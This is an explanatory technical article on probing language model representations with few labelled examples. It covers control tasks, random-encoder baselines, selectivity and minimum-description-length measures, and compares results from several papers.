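# Probing language model representations with few labelled examples

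## What a probe is and what a small training set could show

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. These vectors are the model's representations. The numbers come from training on large amounts of text. Nobody assigned them individual meanings, and people can't interpret them just by looking. A probe is a classifier, usually a small one, that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the representations alone, while the language model stays fixed.

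The method is about a decade old. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies two studies from 2015 as perhaps the first examples. Both trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors encoded. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

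A typical probing experiment uses many thousands of labelled examples. Some researchers have deliberately used far fewer, partly because labels cost money and some model behaviours are so rare that only a few examples exist. Another reason is the argument, incomplete on its own, that if a probe can learn a property from a handful of labels, the representations must make that property easy to extract.

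### A probe for parts of speech

Part of speech is a convenient example because a word's tag depends on its context as well as its spelling. "Run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run". In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags. Building the probe takes four steps.

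1. Run the language model on each sentence.
2. Store the vector that one chosen layer produces for each word. In ELMo this vector has 1,024 numbers.
3. Pair the stored vectors with their tags and train a classifier on some of the pairs.
4. Give the classifier vectors from other sentences, without the tags, and count how often it picks the right one.

The simplest classifier for step 3 is a linear probe, which computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*) for a vector *h*. The matrix *A* has one row of weights per tag, and each row turns the 1,024 numbers in *h* into a single score. The vector *b* shifts the scores, and the softmax function converts the 45 scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the 46,125 numbers in *A* and *b*. For a yes-or-no property, one row is enough, and the probe amounts to a direction in the space of vectors. The further a vector extends along that direction,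 the higher the probability of "yes".

A multilayer probe has one or more hidden layers between its input and output. With one hidden layer it computes softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* replaces every negative number with zero. This lets the probe draw non-linear boundaries between the tags, and a second hidden layer allows more intricate ones. With 1,000 units per hidden layer, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the probe has about 1.07 million weights with one hidden layer and about 2.07 million with two. People who favour linear probes want to find information that is easy to extract, while those who favour multilayer probes reply that the model may store a useful property in a non-linear form, which a linear probe would miss.

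Many properties, such as whether a message is spam, belong to a whole text rather than a word. The experimenter then needs one vector per text, but the rest of the procedure stays the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) probed the open models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B using the vector of the last token, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares that choice with the average over all tokens, the maximum, and a weighted sum.

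### Training labels, test labels and overfitting

Step 4 uses fresh sentences because a classifier can get its training examples right without having found anything general. This is called overfitting, and it usually shows up as higher accuracy on the training set than on the test set. With 1,024 numbers per vector and only 100 training vectors, a linear probe can almost always reproduce every training label, even if the labels were shuffled first. A perfect score on a small training set is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a general pattern.

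Experimenters usually keep a third set, the validation set, for choosing settings such as how strongly to penalise large weights. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) follows this pattern, using 70% of its examples for training, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test. Very small samples leave little to set aside, so Kantamneni and colleagues changed the procedure with the number of labels. With more than 128 labels, they held back a fifth for validation. With 13 to 128, they split the labels into six parts and used each part in turn for validation, and with 4 to 12 they left out two labels at a time. With only two or three, they had none to spare and chose the settings by the score on the training set itself. Their test sets, however, always had at least 100 examples, and 1,945 on average, so "few labels" describes the data used to train the probe, and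 checking the result still takes many more.

How badly a probe can overfit depends on its capacity, which is the range of mappings from vectors to labels, including arbitrary ones, that it can fit. Adding hidden units raises capacity, and penalizing large weights lowers it. Hewitt and Liang also list training set size among the controls on a probe's complexity. A smaller training set reduces the number of arbitrary facts the probe can learn from its labels, which matters just as much for the present question, although it leaves the probe's capacity unchanged.

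### Accuracy, AUC and bits

Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the probe's top choice is correct. It is easy to understand but fairly coarse. Random guessing between two equally common answers gives 50% accuracy. With 45 tags of very unequal frequency, a probe that always chooses the most common tag scores higher than 1 in 45, so the baseline depends on how often each answer occurs in the data.

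For yes-or-no properties, Kantamneni and colleagues report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Two positives and three negatives make six pairs, and if the probe orders five of them correctly, the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Because only the order counts, AUC does not depend on the probe's cut-off between yes and no. A probe trained on ten labels may well find the right direction but put the cut-off in the wrong place, which lowers its accuracy but not its AUC.

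Neither measure registers how confident the probe was. Cross-entropy does. For each test example, take the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, and charge it minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability:

loss = −Σ log₂ p(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is a vector and *yᵢ* its true label. Giving the true label a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and a quarter adds 2. Spreading the probability evenly over 45 tags adds log₂ 45, about 5.5 bits per word. Two probes that choose the right tag, one with probability 0.51 and the other with 0.99, have the same accuracy on that word, but the first adds 0.97 bits and the second 0.014. A probe that confidently chooses the wrong tag, giving the correct one a probability of 0.01, adds 6.6 bits. Voita and Titov (2020) base their measure of a representation on this quantity in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

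### The learning curve, and how few is few

A single score describes a probe trained on one size of training set. To see what the labels contribute, an experimenter trains the probe on increasingly large sets, tests it each time on the same held-out examples, and plots the score against the number of training labels. This plot is called a learning curve. Suppose that probes on two representations reach the same accuracy after 100,000 labels, but one was nearly there after 500 and the other needed 50,000 to get that close. This difference appears in the learning curves but not in the final scores.

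The left-hand end of the curve is jumpy because the result depends on which few examples were sampled and on the random numbers used to start training. Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) used learning curves in *oLMpics* to study whether language models capture simple reasoning, such as comparing ages. To reduce this noise, they trained several times at each size and averaged the results.

People who write about learning from "few" or "small" amounts of data do not mean the same amount.

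| Study | What the probe predicts | Possible labels | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | a yes-or-no property of a text | 2 | 2 to 1,024 |
| Talmor and colleagues | the right answer among a few candidates | 2 to 5 | 62 to about 4,000 |
| Voita and Titov | part of speech | 45 | about 950 to 950,028 |

Voita and Titov give training set sizes as percentages of the data, starting at 0.1%. That is about 950 labels for the Penn Treebank's training words, but about seven for a much smaller set in their paper, which has 6,851 examples of relations between nouns. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set to 400 examples, but each example is a sentence, with nearly 24 tagged words on average, so the probe still has about 9,500 part-of-speech labels.

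The differences shrink somewhat when the labels are divided among the possible answers. With 45 tags, 950 labels average about 21 per tag, fewer than the 31 per answer that 62 labels provide in a two-way choice. But rare tags get fewer than the average. Some may not appear among the first 950 words at all, and a probe cannot learn to assign a tag that is missing from its training data.

Some probes start with weights that are already trained. In most of Talmor and colleagues' tasks, the classifier was the model's own output layer, which pre-training had already fitted to fill in missing words. Training that layer on 62 more examples is different from training a probe with random starting weights on 62 examples.

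### Two sources of a high score

Suppose the part-of-speech probe scores 87.8 after training. Belinkov uses this invented number to ask whether such a score is high or low, which can't be answered without something to compare it with. The score depends on the language model and the data behind it, and on the experimenter's choice of probe and labels.

A probe's accuracy may reflect what it learned from its labels more than what the representation encodes. For example, a representation could record only which word it belongs to. A large probe trained on 950,000 labelled words could still learn a dictionary in which "table" is a noun, "of" is a preposition, and so on. It would tag new sentences rather well, apart from ambiguous words like "run" and words absent from the training set. But it would have learned which words are nouns from the labels, since the representation only identifies each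 word. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that if the representation loses no information about the input, a probe with enough capacity and enough labels can learn any task the experimenter sets.

A spam filter that learned everything from its labels is still a good spam filter, but a probe has a different purpose. According to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), a probe should measure how easy a property is to decode from the vectors, and one that learns the task from its labels spoils the measurement. The concern remains with newer models. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, also treats accuracy as a mixture of what the representation encodes and what the probe can learn, and accepts a score only when it is compared with a declared control.

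### The argument from few labels

Shrinking the training set looks like a way out. A probe with 50 labelled words cannot have compiled a dictionary of English. If it still tags thousands of other words correctly, something in the vectors must be doing the work. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

Premise 1: If a strong regularity links the representations to the labels, a probe can find it from a small labelled sample.

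Premise 2: A probe trained on a small labelled sample predicts the remaining labels well.

Conclusion: A strong regularity links the representations to the labels.

A regularity here is a relation between vectors and labels that a given kind of probe can use on examples outside its training set. The opening premise comes almost word for word from Voita and Titov, who write that a strong regularity "can be revealed using a small subset of the data". They also infer a strong regularity from fast learning, and support this with a derivation about code length. Talmor and colleagues say more cautiously that a model that adapts from fewer examples "arguably has better representations" for the task.

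The argument is not logically valid. It has the same form as "If it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it has rained", where the conclusion may be false because someone may have washed the street. The conclusion needs a further premise, that a small sample would not have been enough without a strong regularity. The best support for this premise is that an arbitrary list has to be learned entry by entry, so 50 labels reveal at most 50 entries, whereas a general rule also covers cases outside the sample. Hewitt and Liang had this intuition in mind when they reduced the number of training sentences.

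The intuition is sound but imperfect, because a few very common words ("the", "of", "and") make up a good part of any English text, and a probe that memorised only those would already tag many of the test words correctly. It is probably better to treat success after few labels as evidence of a strong regularity, which counts to the extent that such success is rarer where the regularity is weak. Experiments have to establish how much rarer it is for each task.

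A probe's failure on a small sample counts against a strong regularity of the kind that probe could have used, but not against other kinds. The experimenter may have picked the wrong layer, or used a linear probe for a property that the model stores in a non-linear form. Taken strictly, Premise 1 also implies that any such failure shows the regularity to be weak, an inference few people would want to rely on.

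### Three claims about one probe

Reports of probing results often slide between three claims:

- A probe can predict the label from the vector.
- A probe can do so after training on few labels.
- The language model itself uses the information when it produces its output.

The least demanding of these is that a probe can predict the label given any amount of training data. The imaginary representation that records only spelling would meet it for most words. Success after few labels shows that prediction is possible and also that this kind of probe finds the relation quickly. A probe that can predict the label may still need a million labels to reach the same accuracy.

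A probe can recover a property from a language model's vectors even if the model doesn't use that property. The probe and the model train at different times and for different purposes, and as Belinkov points out, a probe's score is a correlation between vectors and labels. Barez and colleagues mention that a vector may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe could find this information, perhaps from very few labels, even though removing it wouldn't change the model's output. A model may also rely on a property in a form so complex that a linear probe needs a great many labels to recover it, or never does. However many labels the probe has, an experimenter can show that the model uses a property only by changing the vectors and checking whether the output changes.

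## Random encoders and control tasks

The argument from few labels depends on an estimate of how well a probe would do on the same sample if the language model had contributed no regularity. Researchers get this estimate mainly by replacing either the language model with an untrained network or the labels with arbitrary ones.

### Probing an untrained network

A random encoder is a network with the same architecture as the trained model but with random, untrained weights. It still turns every sentence into vectors that depend on its words, but it has learned no grammar. If a probe scores as well on the random encoder as on the trained model, the score is no evidence that training taught the model anything about the property being probed.

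Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, compared trained and random encoders using three amounts of labelled data. The encoders were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time. The best was a bidirectional language model, which joins the vectors of two networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other the previous word. Its largest version was trained on 63 million sentences. The random encoders had weights drawn from between −0.1 and 0.1. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and assigned the 45 Penn Treebank part-of-speech tags. It was trained on all the labelled sentences, on 10% of them, or on 1%, which is about 400 sentences or roughly 9,500 tagged words.

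Zhang and Bowman also computed a baseline that uses no network. They tagged every occurrence of a word in the test set with that word's most frequent tag in the probe's training set. This baseline is much more accurate than tagging every word as a noun.

| Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | All labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional language model, first layer | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Random encoder, first layer | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
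| Trained word vectors, before any context | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Random word vectors, before any context | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 |
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

With all the labels, the random encoder is three points behind the language model. With 1% of them, it is 20 points behind and has fallen below the lookup table, while the language model has lost about two points. On a harder task, with 1,327 possible tags for how a word combines with its neighbours, the first-layer gap also grows, from 7.6 points with all the labels to 23.0 with 1%.

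### Why fewer labels widen the gap

A random encoder gives each word a random vector and mixes in the neighbouring words with random weights. The result still contains a lot of information about which words were present, but it doesn't place nouns near other nouns. A label for "table" therefore barely helps the probe classify "chair". The probe has to memorise words and their combinations, which it can do far better with 950,000 labels than with 9,500.

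Training a language model gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways, so a label for one noun helps with the others. This is clearest in the two rows without context, where every word has a single fixed vector and the probe can't tell the noun "run" from the verb. With all the labels, trained and random word vectors both reach about 90%, close to the lookup table. With 1% of the labels, the random vectors fall to 79.1%, but the trained vectors still reach 89.7%. That is eight points above the lookup table, which is possible only if the trained vectors help the probe with words it saw rarely or never.

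Mixing in neighbouring words raises the random encoder's accuracy from 90.2% to 93.7% when the probe is trained on all the labels. With 1% of the labels, it lowers accuracy from 79.1% to 74.5%, and a second layer of mixing lowers it to 68.7%. Any particular combination of words is rarer than the words in it, so a small sample covers a smaller share of the combinations than of the words.

Zhang and Bowman tested the memorisation explanation by training probes to name a nearby word. Given the vector for "NLP" in "I love NLP", for example, the probe had to answer "I". Random encoders beat every trained network on this task. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore comes from something other than better recall of the surrounding words. The result is weaker evidence that the probe on the random encoder memorised word combinations, because it shows only that the encoder's vectors contained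 the information needed to do so.

Training doesn't guarantee an advantage either. One of their networks had learned from a million sentences to produce the text next to a given sentence. With 1% of the labels, its first layer scored 73.2%, slightly below the random encoders. One version of an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, scored lower than the random encoder with all the labels (90.8% against 93.7%) but higher with 1% (78.7% against 74.5%). Comparing the two at a single training set size could therefore have favoured either one.

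### What random weights leave in place

Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that add context. A linear probe on the result reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, against 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second. Their comparison isolates what ELMo learned about context, whereas Zhang and Bowman's also includes the effect of training on the word vectors. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) argue in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* that random encoders do well partly because some test examples repeat training examples. Code lengths can separate ELMo from a random encoder even where their accuracies are close.

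One random encoder gives one comparison score, and another draw of the weights might give a different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a significance test based on many draws. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. For a probe, the test statistic is accuracy, and the p-value is

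p = (1 + number of random encoders that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random encoders)

With 100 random encoders, p can't go below 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies the test to BERT, a 2018 language model, with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Each probe trained on 900 of them and predicted whether the other 100 were positive or negative. Every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. None did significantly better than the random encoders, although the later layers showed a rising trend. For part of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random encoders.

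The sentiment result shows that a small training set does not automatically expose random encoders. With 900 labels, about a tenth of Zhang and Bowman's smallest set, the random encoders still did about as well as the trained ones. This is probably because an average of random word vectors preserves information about which words a review contains, and words like "terrible" reveal its sentiment. A probe can learn this link between the vectors and the labels from few examples, but the link comes from the text and would exist without any training of the language model. The paper similarly concludes that layers that fail the test may contain plenty of information about part of speech, most of which was already in the input.

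Random weights damage some kinds of structure more than others. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for single vector components that mark a recognisable property. Its search scored 0.801 on the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 on a randomly initialised copy, where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the copy's above-chance score to similarities between input words that survive the random layers.

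### How to build a control task

Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the trained model and changes the labels. It relies on the distinction between a word type, such as the vocabulary entry "run", and a token, which is one occurrence of "run" in a sentence. Constructing the task for part of speech takes four steps.

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw a tag at random for each type, independently of the others, with the same frequencies as the real tags. "The" might become a plural noun and "run" a preposition.
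3. Relabel the corpus so that every token has the tag drawn for its type, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the relabelled training sentences and measure its accuracy on the relabelled test sentences.

No general rule connects the types to their new tags, so the probe has to learn each type's tag separately. It can still score well on the test sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. It can only guess the tags of the other words, so the highest score it can expect is the share of test tokens whose type appeared in training, plus some correct guesses on the rest.

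Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo's first contextual layer, with these results for part of speech:

| Probe | Restriction | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | none | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
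| Two hidden layers | none | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers | dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The nine probes differ little in accuracy on the real tags (97.0% to 97.5%) but widely on the control task (64.0% to 94.1%). A probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise arbitrary tags for most words, but this size improves its accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a percentage point.

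The larger probe may have memorised the real tags, but this doesn't prove it. The control task measures how much a probe can memorise from these vectors when it has no other way to do the task, and the real task may have an easier solution. A selectivity of 4.5 therefore means that memorisation could explain most of the 97.3 points, not that the representation contributed only 4.5 of them.

Selectivity can be negative. In dependency edge prediction, a probe has to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. For their control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word type a fixed rule of attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control.

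### Ways of restricting the probe

Hewitt and Liang tried several restrictions, looking for those that lower the control score and leave the real one alone.

- **Fewer hidden units.** Going from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity of the one-layer probe from 4.5 to 16.6 and cost it 0.1 points of accuracy. For a linear probe, the equivalent is to limit the rank of its weight matrix, so that it can use only ten directions in the space of vectors.
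- **Dropout.** This sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training. It was the most popular restriction in probing papers at the time, and it did little for the multilayer part-of-speech probes. With two hidden layers, selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4.
- **Weight decay.** A penalty on large weights worked at the right strength, especially for dependency edges, but the right strength wasn't obvious in advance.
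- **Early stopping.** Cutting training short had little effect on part of speech, though it helped the multilayer probes on dependency edges.
- **Fewer training labels.** They cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400. For part of speech this raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. For dependency edges it significantly lowered accuracy on the real task.

The part-of-speech result supports the argument from few labels, because real tags needed fewer examples than arbitrary ones. However, some of the gain in selectivity comes from the small sample itself. With 400 training sentences, more test words are new to the probe, which lowers the best possible control score for any probe on any representation. High selectivity on a small sample is therefore weak evidence unless accuracy on the real task is also high. The dependency result raises a different concern,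 that a probe may need thousands of sentences to learn a relation even when the vectors encode it.

Low selectivity can also affect which mistakes a probe makes. The multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the Treebank tags it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe had built its own category by combining two separate signals, a plural ending and a proper name.

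### Does the control score belong to the probe alone?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) dispute this in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared ordinary probes with a prefix of 200 learned vectors, placed before the input, that steers a language model to produce the tag as its next token. They ran all the methods on the smallest version of GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights.

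| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags (%) | Trained GPT-2, control tags (%) | Random GPT-2, real tags (%) | Random GPT-2, control tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The two baselines lead to opposite conclusions about the prefix. On the random GPT-2 it scores 13.1%, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. But on the trained GPT-2 it has the lowest selectivity of the three methods (19.8, against 24.4 and 40.8), so it seems to memorise the most. Li and colleagues attribute this conflict to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If that were true, randomising GPT-2 would not change control accuracy, but it lowered the multilayer probe's from 69.6% to 45.7%.

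Accuracy on a control task does depend on the representation. The probe must learn each word's random tag and recognise which word a vector belongs to. It can learn the tags only from the labels, because the experimenters drew them after the model had finished training, but how well it recognises the word depends on the representation. Hewitt and Liang's results show this dependence. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores for the same linear probe of 65.2% on ELMo's second contextual layer, 71.2% on the first and 75.7% on the hybrid with random layers. They use this difference to suggest that the first layer's slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy might come from word identities that are easier to read.

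The objection is more serious when selectivity is used to compare representations than when it is used to check a single probe. If two representations differ in selectivity, the reason may be only that words are harder to identify from one of them. A control task can still test whether a given probe could have reached its score on a given set of vectors by memorising. A memorising probe would also depend on how easily words can be identified, so the measurement should include this.

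Li and colleagues treat the random GPT-2 as the better guide to how much the prefix learns by itself, which is debatable. On the trained model, the prefix learned the arbitrary tags well enough to get about three-quarters of the words right, so it can clearly memorise. Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that it fails on the random model because a prefix acts through the network's own layers, which produce mostly noise in a random network. An external probe doesn't have this limitation. The external probes on the random GPT-2 also scored far below the 93.7% in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. The network and the data were different, and Li and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, so some of the gap may reflect unfinished learning.

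### Two controls for position in a chain of thought

A probe might exploit position as well as word identity, which was a concern for Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took the vector of each token in a language model's chain of thought (the steps it writes out before its answer) and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of the vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B were recovering.

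Linear probes predicted these labels with a mean AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen over 25 tasks. All the vectors from a question went into either the training data or the test data, so the probes were never tested on a chain they had partly seen in training. The probes had plenty of labels, with 250 questions in most tasks and about 200 labelled vectors per question on average. But vectors from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore estimate how far along the chain a vector comes from and predict the usual success rate at that point, without detecting anything about the reasoning.

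The origin control gives one random label to all the vectors at the same position, say the 40th token of every chain, and keeps the overall share of "recovering" labels unchanged. This is Hewitt and Liang's method with position in place of word type. A probe can predict these labels only by decoding the position and memorising each position's label. Control probes reached a mean AUC of about 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, so the vectors contain some information about position. The real probes scored 0.22 and 0.20 higher, so memorising a label for each position cannot fully explain their performance.

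In the within-position control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffle the real labels among the vectors at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random. A probe can then learn only the success rate at each position, which yields a mean AUC of only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. The real probes score 0.28 and 0.26 higher on average, and they score higher in all 50 combinations of model and task. So the tendency of early tokens to succeed more often explains very little of the real probes' performance. The weakest case is Qwen on questions about causal judgement, where the real probe reaches just 0.52, slightly below its origin control.

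Shuffling labels within a position breaks their connection to everything about a vector except its position. The probe's remaining advantage might come from how close the model is to a solution, which is the interesting possibility, or from how easy the question is or which token the model has just written. Separating these explanations would require further controls, such as shuffling labels among questions of similar difficulty.

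### Shuffled labels and other recent controls

Many recent papers cite Hewitt and Liang for a simpler procedure than theirs. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", without requiring that a word always keep the same label. This changes what the control measures. If every example gets its own random label, nothing a probe learns in training carries over to the test examples, so probes of any capacity will score at about chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this result for a three-way task, where mean accuracy over 13 models was 0.332 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels.

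A probe's score on random labels establishes the chance level for a particular dataset and procedure, and can expose inflated scores, for instance from choosing the best of many layers on the test data. It can't show how much the probe learned by itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The probe scored 87.98% with real labels and 28.24% with random ones, and the paper concludes that it reads out information already in the model and does no separate computation. The scores don't support that conclusion, because a probe that worked out the answers by itself, from whatever the vectors contain about the question, would also fail on random labels. A linear probe scored only 31.85%, so the attention probe's extra capacity clearly mattered, but the random-label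 score can't show how the probe used it.

Other controls preserve some structure when they randomise labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses tasks where the correct label changes through a sequence, and swaps whole series of labels between sequences so that each position keeps its usual mix of labels. On a task about nested brackets, predicting from position alone gives an accuracy of 0.242. Control probes stay within about 0.001 of that, while the real probes reach 1.000. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes for the meaning categories of words and shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and spelling type. It also trains a probe on those surface features alone. With 20 shuffles per category, a probe that beats them all gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/21 or about 0.048, which is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

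A different approach is to test probes only on words that are absent from the training set, so that memorising words doesn't help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this with probes that predict how many characters of a certain kind a word contains. For few-label probes, this removes the advantage of memorising "the" and "of". It works less well for part of speech, because either the training set or the test set would lose the most common words.

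Hewitt and Liang's rule is also hard to apply when the label belongs to a whole text, because a text seldom occurs twice. For this reason, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used both kinds of baseline in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*. For part of speech in six languages, they built a word-type control task and found positive selectivity at every layer for every language except Igbo, which had little text in the models' training data. They compared the models with an untrained LSTM for news topics, and with copies of the models that had random weights for names, which can span several words.

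Selectivity figures from different papers may not be comparable. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as task accuracy minus control accuracy, which gives 26.0 points for their linear probe. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides that difference by the control accuracy, which would give 0.37 for the same probe.

When labels apply to whole texts, a control can also leave out the language model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on counts of three- to five-character sequences from the text, weighted by how distinctive they are, instead of on the model's vectors. It also tries a random projection, which reduces each vector to 64 numbers, and rightly warns that this is not a chance baseline, because the 64 numbers keep some of the original information. The character counts are probably the more useful comparison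 for a few-label probe. If a classifier using only those counts learns equally fast from the same 50 labels, the probe's success is no evidence that the language model made the property easier to find.

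## From regular labels to short codes

Researchers who compare a trained model with a random encoder, or real tags with arbitrary ones, usually do so at one or a few training set sizes. Voita and Titov noticed that earlier researchers often saw clear differences from these baselines only after shrinking the training set or the probe by hand. They wanted one number for the whole learning curve, so they replaced accuracy with the length of a message, in bits, and argued that this length reflects the strength of the regularity between vectors and labels.

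### Alice, Bob and the missing labels

Alice has *n* vectors and their labels. Bob has the same vectors but no labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

If she ignores the vectors, she can use the uniform code, which spends the same number of bits on every label. With *K* possible labels, the message takes

L_uniform = *n* log₂ *K*

bits. For the 950,028 training words of the Penn Treebank and its 45 tags, that is about 5.2 million bits.

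Suppose that Alice and Bob already share a trained probe, which converts each vector into probabilities for the possible labels. Alice can then use short codewords for probable labels and longer ones for the rest. With the best such code, the length of the whole message in bits is within one bit of the probe's total cross-entropy loss on the labels. A better probe, which has a lower loss, therefore shortens the message by about the same number of bits as it lowers the loss.

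But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and he can't train one without labels. If the message length ignored this, a huge probe that had memorised every label would reduce it to almost zero. The message must therefore also contain, directly or indirectly, whatever Bob needs to reproduce the probe. This is the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the explanation itself. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978 (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*).

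### Sending the weights

Alice could send the probe's weights first and then the labels, encoded with that probe. This is a two-part code. It is far too long if she sends each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number. The probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 2.07 million weights, which would take 66 million bits, nearly 13 times as many as sending the labels without a probe. Blier and Ollivier (2018) make the same point about image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. A network with a million weights would take about 200 times as many bits as the uniform code for the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

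The variational code sends each weight only as precisely as necessary. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a distribution β instead of a single value for each weight. The distribution is wide where the exact value makes little difference to the predictions and narrow where it matters. The expected length of the message is

L_variational = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)]

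The first term is the code length of the model, and the second is the code length of the data, averaged over weights θ drawn from β. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far β has moved from α, so a weight whose distribution stays at its prior adds no bits. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights of zero. Training with this prior removes whole neurons from the probe, and the experimenter can count those that remain.

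### Letting Bob train the probe himself

In the online (or prequential) code, Alice never sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed. They also divide the data into blocks ending at positions *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S = *n*. They then proceed as follows.

1. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. She and Bob each train a probe on those labels. Since they use the same procedure and seed, they end up with identical probes.
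3. Alice encodes the next block with her probe, and Bob decodes it with his.
4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

The length of the message is

L_online = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ+1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where *i* runs from 1 to *S* − 1, and θᵢ stands for the weights after training on the first *t*ᵢ labels. Bob's initial lack of a probe makes the message longer because the first probes, trained on few labels, predict badly.

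This length is also an area under a learning curve. Write ℓ(*t*) for the average loss per new label of a probe trained on *t* labels. A block's cost is its number of labels times that loss:

L_online = *t*₁ log₂ *K* + Σᵢ (*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) ℓ(*t*ᵢ)

On a plot of loss against the number of training labels, each term is a rectangle as wide as the block and as high as the loss. Together the rectangles fill the area under a stepped version of the learning curve, and smaller blocks make the steps finer. When a probe learns quickly, its curve drops early and the area under it is smaller.

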